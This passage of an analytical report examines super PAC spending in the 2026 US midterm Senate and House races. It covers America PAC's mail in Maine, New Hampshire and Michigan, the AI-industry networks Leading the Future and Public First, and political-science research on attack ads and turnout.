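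Collins told reporters on September 3, "I wasn't aware of that donation," adding that she had known Musk would get involved in campaigns. America PAC had bought the mail itself rather than making a donation, and the ban on coordination meant that her campaign should not have known the details in advance. But the Bangor Daily News (2026) had reported a month earlier that Musk intended to spend heavily on helping her.

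Davis reports that America PAC made four payments for the Maine race to Red Maverick Media, Collins's main direct mail company. The firm already had experience promoting Collins to Maine voters. FEC rules allow a campaign and a super PAC to hire the same firm, provided the firm does not use or pass on private information about the campaign's plans, so firms often assign separate staff to each client. The payments don't show that anyone broke these rules.

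When asked about Musk's time at the Department of Government Efficiency, Collins said she didn't agree with him on everything but shared his wish to eliminate waste. Jackson had already accused Musk of trying to buy a government that would serve his interests, and said in a social media post, "He really doesn't care about Susan. He cares about him."

America PAC declined to comment on its first filing, so any explanation of why it promoted Collins is inference. The best explanation is probably that the group could not count on Republicans to vote for her. An ad aimed at Ohio Republicans could leave out Jon Husted because they already preferred him to Sherrod Brown. But in January 2026, Trump had said that Collins and several other Republicans "should never be elected again". By late March he was saying he hoped she would win, according to Michigan Public's *Susan Collins brings federal dollars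 to Maine* (2026). Vice President JD Vance told a Bangor audience in May that he sometimes got frustrated with her, then praised her independence.

America PAC was trying to reach Trump supporters who often skip midterms, and some of them must have remembered the January version. An attack on Jackson would have given them a reason to dislike him, but not to turn out for a senator who sometimes votes against Trump.

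Positive mail would also have suited the independents who had kept Collins in office. Axios wrote in 2025 that her challenge was to separate herself from Trump without alienating his base. Praise for her record could appeal to both independents and Trump's base. An attack like the Texas ads might have made the race seem more like a national party contest, which was bad for a Republican in Maine.

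Timing is a simpler explanation. Collins had been certain to be the Republican nominee for months, but anyone who had prepared material about Platner had to throw it away in July, so mail about Collins was easier to have ready by late August.

Musk also had a business reason to help Collins. She chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending, including money for SpaceX contracts. That might explain why so much of the early mail was about her, but not why it was positive, because Husted sat on the same committee and America PAC's September ad in Ohio attacked Brown.

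America PAC did not extend its online attacks to Jackson in September, and it is unclear whether it did later. Its second filing, on September 4, added nearly $2.9 million nationally, almost half of it in Texas, according to The Copper Courier. That left about $1.5 million for all other House and Senate races combined, so Maine's share was probably small. The group's October digital buy listed under Matt Dunlap, a Democrat running for the House in Maine, suggests that it was willing to run negative ads online there.

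Collins hardly depended on America PAC. By October 19, a network of super PACs and nonprofits had booked about $126 million in ads to re-elect her, according to *Untangling the massive outside money web behind Susan Collins* (Shepherd, 2026). America PAC's August mail cost about one seven-hundredth of that. Jackson won by about 41,000 votes. Turnout was 65.7 percent, 10 points lower than in Collins's 2020 race, which coincided with a presidential election. Many occasional voters stayed home, as America PAC had feared, but the turnout figure does not show which party they would have helped.

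### New Hampshire: mail against Chris Pappas

In New Hampshire, America PAC's August mail was almost entirely negative. Materials opposing Pappas made up at least 98 percent of the $91,458.50 the group spent on the race.

The Texas filings suggest that America PAC divided its mail evenly between support and opposition while its digital ads were one-sided, but it evidently also bought mail that it counted only as opposition. If it split its August mail evenly in every other Senate race, New Hampshire alone would have raised the ratio of opposition to support in the first filing from one to about 1.3.

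The Republican was John E. Sununu, who served one Senate term before losing the seat in 2008 to Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat. Shaheen was now retiring. Sununu's brother, Chris, and their father, John H., are both former governors.

The mail went out before the September 8 primaries, when neither party had chosen its nominee. Pappas was the favourite in the Democratic contest and won it with about 65 percent. By naming only Pappas, America PAC could start early without asking Republicans to support someone they had not yet nominated. It also avoided reintroducing Sununu, who had been out of office for 17 years. These reasons are inferred from the timing, but they help explain the contrast with Maine, where Collins was a sitting senator with a secure nomination and a reputation of her own. Sununu's only comparable advantage was a well-known name.

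Musk may also have had a personal reason, since Pappas had strongly criticised his work at the Department of Government Efficiency. Pappas's campaign manager, Rachel Petri, accused Musk of trying to buy the seat and called Sununu a "rubber stamp" for Trump's agenda. Sununu's office did not answer a request for comment.

America PAC had put more than $1 million into the race by October 28, according to *In New Hampshire's Senate race, a closer look* (Gopalakrishnan and Matherly, 2026). That is at least ten times the August figure. Because it is a single total, it can't show whether the later spending stayed negative or how much of it moved from mail to digital ads.

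America PAC's national ratio looks much less unusual when compared with other groups' spending in New Hampshire. By October, outside groups had reported spending $31.0 million against Pappas and $10.8 million for Sununu, according to Semblen's analysis *New Hampshire Senate 2026 ads*. That is $2.90 of opposition for every dollar of support, almost exactly the ratio that drew attention to America PAC. Groups on the other side spent $22.0 million against Sununu and $3.0 million for Pappas, or more than seven to one.

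The candidates' finances may explain part of that difference. Pappas had raised $23.7 million by October 14, enough to pay for his own positive ads, so his allies could concentrate on Sununu. Sununu had raised only $5.7 million and needed outside groups to promote him. America PAC contributed between 2 and 3 percent of the outside money on his side.

Pappas won by nearly 14 points, the widest margin in the Maine and New Hampshire races. He kept the seat for Democrats and became the first openly gay man elected to the Senate, as Scripps News' *Chris Pappas wins New Hampshire Senate race* (2026) reported.

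### Michigan: from registration ads to attacks

America PAC sent less mail to Michigan in August than to the other two states, but by late September Michigan was the only one where it had begun attacking the Democratic Senate candidate online. The group supported Mike Rogers, a former Republican congressman, mainly by attacking his Democratic opponent, El-Sayed, first over transgender issues and later over socialism. El-Sayed's campaign accused Musk of trying to buy the seat; Jackson and Pappas's manager had made similar accusations.

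The 2024 presidential results may help explain why Michigan got these ads and the other two states did not. Trump had carried all five states where the group was attacking Senate Democrats online by September 22, while Kamala Harris had won Maine and New Hampshire. A Republican can win a Trump state if enough of Trump's supporters turn out again, but in a Harris state the Republican also needs some of her voters, and making loyal Republicans angry at the Democrat won't win them over. America PAC has not given this as its reason, and it was willing to attack in a Harris state, since it sent negative mail about Pappas.

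Larger groups were already buying television time in Michigan. The Senate Leadership Fund had committed $51 million to the race by late August, including a $6 million campaign against El-Sayed, according to Campaigns & Elections' *5 Ad Buys Worth Watching This Cycle*. Musk's large gifts came in September, so they can't have paid for that commitment. The Democratic group Senate Majority PAC had started with $3 million of television ads attacking Rogers.

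United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent $32 million trying to help Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman, defeat El-Sayed in the primary. It then planned to spend heavily for Rogers, but held back after he and his allies reportedly worried that the ads would hurt his campaign. El-Sayed was a prominent critic of Israel, and a large AIPAC campaign might have helped him make the election about who was paying to stop him. Musk's involvement carried a similar risk, though America PAC's targeted ads were less conspicuous than a television campaign.

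El-Sayed led Rogers by 49.8 percent to 44.9 percent in the final polling average cited in *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects* (Mesa, 2026). Polls from the last week put his lead between 1 and 11 points. Two days before the election, Stevens withdrew her support for El-Sayed and endorsed Rogers, too late for the polls to measure the effect. El-Sayed won the open seat (Associated Press, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026), which Democrats have held since 1979.

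## How two AI-funded networks spent their money

The two biggest AI-industry-funded networks in the 2026 midterms, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent about $62 million on House and Senate races. Leading the Future's main donors are OpenAI's president and investors in the company, and Public First's best-known donor is Anthropic. More than 80 percent of the money paid for messages supporting candidates. Most of the rest went to a campaign against one Democrat, Alex Bores, in a New York primary that ended before America PAC bought its first midterm ads.

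OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was founded by former OpenAI employees who thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety. Both companies stress that the political groups are independent of them, according to Wieder's June report in the Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the technology critic Molly White nonetheless thinks the fight between the networks reflects the companies' commercial rivalry.

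### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support candidates in both parties who were friendly to the AI industry and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its stated aim is a "national regulatory framework for AI," which NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. Attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws had failed twice in 2025, so the network needed more members who would vote for such limits.

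*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, puts the network's main funding at $125 million. The donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna Brockman; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI; and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

That total probably counts $50 million twice. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network's page in White's tracker of FEC filings, shows only $75.1 million raised by the main committee. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million of that and the Brockmans $25 million. A committee can list a partnership's gift under both the firm and its partners, as America PAC did with Musk's gifts through United States of America Inc. Counting the $50 million twice and adding the Brockmans' $25 million would give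 exactly $125 million.

The network's bank balance also fits the lower figure. Koltai found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, so donations of $125 million would have left it with more than $70 million. The whole network had reported only $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. In April the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported, but that total also covered affiliated groups and may have included pledges.

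Leading the Future gives most of its money to other super PACs, which buy the ads. It gave $20 million to Think Big, which works in Democratic contests, and $20 million to American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A third group, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising only in mid-October. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on AI policy and does not have to name its donors.

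The network copied this design from the crypto super PAC Fairshake, and the two share a strategist. Splitting the work by party lets the same donors pay for an ad praising a Democrat for fighting Trump and another praising a Republican for supporting him, under different sponsors' names.

### Public First Action and Anthropic's condition

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Its central group is Public First Action, a nonprofit that says it works for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" and that the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards," according to WYSU (2026). Koltai reports that Anthropic's gifts have since reached $40 million.

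The two networks' aims are closer than their rivalry suggests, because both accept that Congress may write national rules for AI. Leading the Future wants those rules to replace state laws, while Public First wants to keep state laws unless the federal protections are strong enough. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics think Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its own business.

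Public First Action funds three super PACs. By the time of Koltai's investigation, it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, led by the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. It had also given $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC, which passed most of its own money to the other two.

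*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept investigation (Sledge, 2026), reports that Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not use the company's gifts on elections. That seems to conflict with the $24.3 million the nonprofit gave its super PACs, which exist to influence elections.

Public First Action raised more than enough from other donors to cover everything it gave its super PACs. It said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that only $20 million of this came from Anthropic. The company's condition doesn't apply to personal gifts, and its staff also gave the super PACs about $3.2 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

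Anthropic can truthfully say that its corporate money did not buy campaign ads, provided that Public First Action kept the funds apart. Outsiders can't check this, because the nonprofit doesn't name its other donors or publish its accounts as a super PAC must. The condition also has limited practical effect, because if Anthropic pays for policy work and staff, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

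### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks mostly avoided each other's races. The exception was the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The Manhattan district is safely Democratic, so the primary would in effect choose its next member of Congress.

Bores, a state legislator and former data scientist at the software company Palantir, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, six months before the primary. The act requires major AI companies to be open about their safety protocols and to report safety incidents promptly. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state laws of this kind.

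Leading the Future used Think Big to attack Bores, who had regulated the technology industry. The ads that Wieder describes portrayed him as untrustworthy and brought up his support from technology billionaires, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores win his seat in the state legislature in 2022. "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" one narrator asked. The ads appealed to Democrats' distrust of technology billionaires, although Leading the Future itself depended on them.

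Jobs and Democracy PAC countered with television and online ads defending Bores. One ad said that as a computer engineer he had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act to hold big technology companies accountable. A smaller super PAC, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million for Bores. Its two largest donors work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

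Most of the spending against Bores came before most of the spending for him. On June 8, about two weeks before the vote, Citation Needed's *Networks* showed $6.2 million from Leading the Future against Democrats, apparently all of it against Bores, and $5.9 million from Public First in support of Democrats, including some outside New York. Public First's final total for Bores alone was $13.2 million, so it must have reported at least $7.3 million of that after June 8. Leading the Future added roughly $2 million in the same period and finished at about $8.2 million.

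Together the two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their primary spending. Some accounts put the spending for Bores higher. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million, which matches the combined total for Public First and Dream NYC.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. It is unclear how much the attacks contributed to his loss. AI-funded groups spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, and the field also included a member of the Kennedy family and George Conway, a well-known critic of Trump. Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Congress from the result, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that one benefit of the spending was that it had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

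The network may also have wanted to warn legislators in other states. Sledge describes the crypto industry's method, which the AI groups adopted, as building a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who support unwelcome regulation. A legislator elsewhere who was considering sponsoring a similar bill would have noticed what happened to Bores. Such a warning works only if the targeted candidate loses, though it matters little who wins the seat.

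### The networks' oppose-to-support ratios

America PAC's ratio of about three to one covers only Senate races, but the table gives the ratios for all the House and Senate races that each AI network entered, using the totals in White's tracker. The Leading the Future figures date from after the election, and the Public First figures date from October 22.

| Network | Supporting candidates | Opposing candidates | Oppose-to-support ratio | Ratio without the Bores race |
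|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $29.4 million | $8.2 million | 0.28 | 0 |
| Public First | $22.1 million | $0.84 million | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Leading the Future spent 28 cents on attacks for every dollar of support. To the nearest $100,000, all of its attack spending was against Bores in the New York race, and it supported candidates in 49 other contests. Excluding the New York race more than doubles Public First's ratio of attack spending to support, because it removes $13.2 million of support for Bores but none of the group's few attacks.

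Nearly all of Public First's early attack money went into one Florida House race, a Republican primary. The network spent $857,400 supporting Scott Singer and $740,300 opposing Daniel Franzese. America PAC reported an even split between support and opposition for its first Texas mail, and Public First's split was close to that, but in a primary.

Public First then spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). This spending came too late to be included in the October 22 totals. Including it raises the network's ratio to between 0.06 and 0.07, or about 0.16 without the Bores race. Any support spending in the final days would lower both figures slightly.

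The ratio of opposition to support spending depends on the date of the count for these groups, as it does for America PAC, but it moved in the opposite direction. Leading the Future's ratio was 0.53 on June 8, in the middle of its campaign against Bores. It fell by nearly half after the primary, when the group spent almost entirely on support. America PAC's ratio started near one to one in August and rose.

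A fairer comparison with America PAC would use Senate races alone. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina and $1.2 million supporting Julia Letlow in Louisiana, its two large Senate campaigns. All of its opposition money went into a House race, so its Senate ratio is zero. Public First spent $808,300 supporting Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and $263,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts in his Nebraska primary, and little or nothing against any Senate candidate. All four of the supported candidates are Republicans.

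### Primaries and safe seats

Sledge's investigation compared the networks' FEC filings with independent ratings of how competitive each race was. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election. About $2.3 million of that, or 31 percent, went to Graham's race, the only one of its races that the ratings site FiftyPlusOne classed as competitive. Public First had spent $1.1 million, all of it within the previous few days. These amounts fit the 5 percent figure, since 5 percent of the networks' $59.2 million total is about $3 million, which would be the $2.3 million spent on Graham's race plus roughly what Public First spent against Evans.

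Stan, citing WIRED, reports that Leading the Future finished with about $10 million in general election spending, still mostly in safe seats. Even if all of the extra $2.6 million from the last week had gone to contested races, the two networks' combined share would have risen only to about 9 percent.

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that 72 percent of spending by crypto and AI super PACs went to competitive contests. This figure counts close primaries as competitive and includes the crypto industry's huge campaign against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. It is compatible with The Intercept's 5 percent, which measures only how much the two AI networks did to decide which party would control Congress.

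The two AI-funded networks spent about 82 percent of their money on primaries, compared with 19 percent for all outside groups in House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Outside money, race by race* (2026).

Observers have offered two reasons. The first is that the networks wanted allies more than a particular majority. "The goal may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress," Sledge says in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Candidates in safe seats suit that goal because they are almost certain to be in Congress to return the favour.

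Backing safe candidates also produces an impressive record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman could still advertise a success rate of roughly 92 percent.

The other reason is that AI had become unpopular. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. A rival group, Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll, and respondents may care less about campaign finance when they vote. Still, a party in a close race would have had good reason to ask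 the networks to stay away.

A preference for safe allies explains where the networks spent their money but not why they left so much unspent. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead, but Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Public First, whose donors wanted the opposite policy, also held back. Since both sides became cautious at the same time, the public mood is a likely cause, although neither network has said so. Leading the Future might also have been saving money to frighten the next Congress.

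The one big exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future supported Graham, the sitting senator. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races had lost. Public First could claim one clear success in Colorado, where the Democrat Manny Rutinel, whom America PAC had attacked with a fake picture, beat Evans.

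Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all in Senate races that America PAC cared about. All three candidates lost. White's account of those races mentions no money from Leading the Future or Public First.

Meta concentrated on state politics, which Schedule E does not cover. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, lists Meta's groups as Forge the Future in Texas, Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, a California committee, and a fund of about $45 million that had spent nothing as of that entry's last update.

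### Ads that seldom mentioned AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates, using sources that included Google's public archive of political ads. Many of the ads never mentioned AI. They also took opposite positions on Trump depending on the audience.

Leading the Future paid for messages supporting candidates from both parties. Think Big told Democrats in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Public First's groups also supported candidates from both parties in Texas, where Defending Our Values backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy backed the Democrat Colin Allred.

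In June, Wieder had noticed the same pattern of AI money paying for ads that weren't about AI. A Public First ad in Utah quoted Trump's praise for Representative Celeste Maloy, and an ad for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, said she stood up to drug companies.

It makes sense for an interest group to leave its interest out of its ads. Voters need a reason to like the candidate, and in 2026 a promise of lighter rules for AI companies would not have appealed to most of them. The candidate will learn who paid for the ad anyway, so the group can earn the candidate's gratitude without mentioning AI policy to voters.

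Some of the support may have had little to do with AI. Public First said it backed Maloy because she had worked on AI regulation and shown leadership on it. Her primary opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected political loyalty, noting that Chris Stewart, who helped found the network, had held her seat before her. Both explanations could be right.

Koltai's sample covers only online video, so it leaves out what the networks said in mail, in text messages and on broadcast television. The Google searches linked in the article stop at October 23 and miss the last days of the campaign, when Public First was attacking Evans and Building the Future had just started to advertise. Neither group spent enough in those days to change the general finding, but the late ads may have been harsher or more open about AI than the earlier ones.

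Candidates talked about the industry more than the industry-funded networks did. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight itself campaigns for this accountability, and its broad definition includes ads that link Republicans to Musk. One of its examples shows how the networks' support could backfire. Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout in a Republican primary in North Carolina, and a general election ad then attacked her for being backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance spent another $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

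### Payments through Delaware companies

Leading the Future's filings show which candidates it helped but not who did the work. American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million since December 2025 to the company Summit Ridge Media Group. Think Big had paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. (The two networks together coincidentally spent the same amount on the Bores race.) Both companies were new and registered in Delaware.

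In a typical entry from April 2026, American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge $250,000 for "media placement / text messaging" in a special election for a House seat in Georgia. The address on the form is a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada. Media placement and text messaging are different kinds of campaigning, and the form doesn't show how much went to each or which firm placed the ads.

Campaign Legal Center, the watchdog that had complained about America PAC's voter payments in April, filed an FEC complaint about these companies in May. It alleged that each super PAC had sent more than 90 percent of its spending that year through its Delaware company, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The two companies had registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their official locations.

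The legal argument is that a committee must name the consultants, pollsters and advertisers it pays, and that routing the money through a shell company defeats the purpose of disclosure. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the watchdog, told The Intercept that the real vendors might not want the public to know they worked for AI interests. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. Campaigns often pay one firm that then hires others, so the argument depends on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern did real work of their own. The FEC had too few members to act on complaints, so it couldn't settle the dispute before the election.

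None of this affects the oppose-to-support ratios, which don't depend on who received the money. But spending on different media is harder to compare, because a single large payment can cover production, television time, mail and consulting.

Spending that isn't reported on Schedule E also leaves a larger gap than the hidden vendors do. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Subtracting the $50 million that may be double-counted leaves about twice what the two networks spent for and against congressional candidates. Some of the rest was still unspent, and some went to policy campaigns and state races, where much of it is impossible to trace.

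### How the networks compare with America PAC

America PAC spent $86.7 million on the general election races decided by mid-November, more than the two AI networks spent on primaries and general elections combined. The groups also used their money differently in almost every respect.

| | America PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party helped | Republicans | Both, about equally | Mostly Democrats, because of Bores |
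| Type of race | General elections, mainly contested ones | Primaries and safe seats | Primaries |
| Timing | From mid-August | Two-thirds spent by July 9 | About 85 percent spent by July 9 |
| Tone | About three dollars of opposition per dollar of support in Senate races | Support, except against Bores | Support, with a few attacks on Republicans |
| Known media | Mail, online and streaming ads | Online video, mail and text messages | Television and online ads |
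| Donors | Named, almost all Musk | Named for the super PACs, hidden for the nonprofit | Partly hidden behind the nonprofit |
| AI as a subject | Absent from the ads that news reports describe | Rare outside the Bores race | Rare outside the Bores race |

The timing row compares the final totals with Citation Needed's *Networks* as it stood on July 9. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and another $18.8 million supporting Democrats and attacking Bores. In Texas, however, the network had spent only on Republicans as of mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

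The two groups differed in tone mostly because they wanted different things. Musk's America PAC wanted Republicans to control Congress, so it didn't need the candidates it helped to be grateful, and it had already given up on goodwill from Democrats. An industry that wants votes on a particular bill does need grateful candidates, and it also needs to avoid making enemies in whichever party wins. Leading the Future would have lost goodwill among Democrats, who won the Senate, if it had attacked one of their Senate candidates.

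In a primary, a group has another reason to support a candidate rather than attack one. If four candidates are competitive, an attack on one helps the other three, some of whom the group may not like. Supporting a favourite is a more precise use of the money. Leading the Future could ignore this in New York because it was trying to stop Bores rather than elect a particular candidate.

Think Big's campaign against Bores was the closest the AI networks came to America PAC's approach, though the resemblance is limited. Both groups ran one-sided attacks on a Democrat and chose a theme other than their own main interest. But America PAC was trying to get Republicans to turn out against the other party, while Think Big was trying to persuade Democrats who would vote in the primary anyway to choose a different Democrat.

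America PAC was the most open of the three about its money. Its public filings show that Musk paid for nearly everything and list ordinary political firms such as Red Maverick Media. It was less open about its voter payments in 2024, when it used a Musk company much as Leading the Future later used Summit Ridge and Lantern. Musk's fame also gave Democrats a fundraising theme, a problem the AI networks mostly avoided. Few voters would have recognised American Mission or Jobs and Democracy PAC, or been able to tell from the names that AI money was involved.

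## What research says about attack ads and turnout mail

Researchers have found little sign that attacks win more votes than praise or bring out more supporters, so America PAC's three-to-one ratio is hard to justify on either ground. An outside group does, however, have a good reason to run the attacks itself instead of leaving them to the candidate.

### Why candidates leave attacks to outside groups

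Candidates who attack an opponent often damage themselves. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 111 separate studies. Feelings towards the target worsened in 22 of 31 findings, and feelings towards the attacker in 33 of 40.

Outside groups can spare the candidate some of this backlash. *Attacks without consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three experiments in which people watched the same negative ad with different sponsors named. According to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, viewers thought worst of the candidate the ad helped when they believed that candidate had paid for it, and best when they believed an outside group had. The most likely reason is that many voters don't connect candidates with the ads that groups run for them.

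Heavy attack spending is also not new. Lau and colleagues cite a 2006 count that found 83 percent of ads from the Democrats' House campaign committee and 89 percent from the Republicans' were negative. America PAC's 75 percent is lower than both, though it measures Senate dollars rather than ads.

The advantage may shrink once viewers learn who is paying. For *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (2016), Dowling, Fowler and colleagues recruited 2,020 people online to read about an invented state senate race and watch an ad attacking the incumbent. Some viewers saw a disclaimer naming only the sponsor, "USA Forward." Others saw a list of its top donors, who had each given between $1.1 million and $3 million, and others learned that the incumbent's opponent had paid for the ad.

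The incumbent's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale in every version, and it fell least when the opponent sponsored the ad. About as many people still supported the incumbent after seeing the donor list as after seeing the opponent's name. Naming rich donors may therefore cancel a group's advantage, but the evidence is weak because neither version differed significantly from the ordinary disclaimer, which named only the group.

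Musk is far more famous than any invented donor, but people who saw America PAC's ads might not have thought of him. The standard federal disclaimer names the group, and "America PAC" is about as informative as "USA Forward." The group also aimed its ads at likely Republicans, many of whom presumably like Musk. The bigger danger was that Democrats would hear about him from the news and their own party's fundraising appeals.

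Musk's side had already run into that problem in Wisconsin. Reuters' *In Wisconsin court race, megadonor Musk’s role helps fuel Democratic turnout* (2025) describes him appearing at a rally before his candidate's heavy defeat. We can't know how the election would have gone without him, though, and a scholar quoted in Virginia Tech's *Elon Musk retains power, influence despite Wisconsin loss, expert explains* (2025) pointed out that a court race is a poor guide to a midterm.

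A survey experiment on another polarising Republican supports the idea of a backlash. *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* (2024), by researchers at the University of Chicago and Tufts, reports "suggestive evidence" that Trump's endorsement reduces support for a hypothetical Republican in a general election. An endorsement is much more visible than a donation, so Musk's money probably did less harm of this kind than his appearance on stage in Wisconsin.

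### Whether attacks win votes

On average, attacks win no more votes than positive messages. Lau and colleagues examined 43 findings on vote choice, and only 12 favoured the attacker. After they adjusted for sample size and measurement error, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Each study compared negative messages with positive or milder ones, so the result concerns tone and doesn't mean that advertising is useless.

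They also found that people remember negative ads somewhat better. That may help explain why consultants trust them.

Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck randomly assigned 34,000 people to watch real campaign ads or a car insurance commercial, then asked them about the candidates. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) reports that, across 59 experiments with 49 ads, an ad moved a candidate's rating by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

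The fictional incumbent's rating fell at least 20 times as far. Viewers knew almost nothing about him beyond a short write-up, whereas nearly everyone already had an opinion of Trump and Hillary Clinton. An attack on a familiar politician such as Sherrod Brown should therefore have moved fewer people than an attack on a newcomer such as Josh Turek.

Attack ads had a possible advantage in the 2016 tests, moving voting intentions 2.8 points more than promotional ads did, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points either way. They did slightly worse on candidates' ratings. Ads from outside groups moved voting intentions about two points less than ads from campaigns, again within the margin of error. This doesn't contradict Dowling and Wichowsky, who tested the same ad with different sponsors, because the groups and campaigns in 2016 had made different ads.

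It is easy to read too much into one ad's success. The results varied from ad to ad no more than chance would produce. The largest effect in any week was 0.43 points on the rating scale, for an ad called "Example," according to the researchers' *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*. A consultant who had tested only that ad would have thought it highly effective.

Field experiments, which measure the effect of contact during real campaigns, give an even lower estimate. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of ads and personal contact on whom people vote for in a general election is zero.

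They found two exceptions. Contact long before election day can change minds, but the effect fades. Persuasion can also work when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign works unusually hard to find voters who might switch. America PAC's ads accused Democrats of holding such positions, but the group was not looking for those voters.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect from digital ads. They randomised ads that people saw more than 1.1 million times and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. Their estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

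On this evidence, America PAC probably gained or lost few votes by choosing attacks over praise. Its claims about transgender issues carried an extra risk, because fact-checking effectively counters attacks that use misinformation, according to Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows*. But people targeted with the ads may never have seen the fact-checks.

### Getting occasional voters to the polls

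America PAC mainly wanted to raise turnout, and research gives slightly more support to using attacks for that purpose. Lau and colleagues examined 57 tests of whether negative campaigns keep people at home, as researchers once feared, and found an average effect near zero. They also found signs that attacks bring partisans out to vote while discouraging independents, which is close to what America PAC was counting on. But only nine studies addressed this, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

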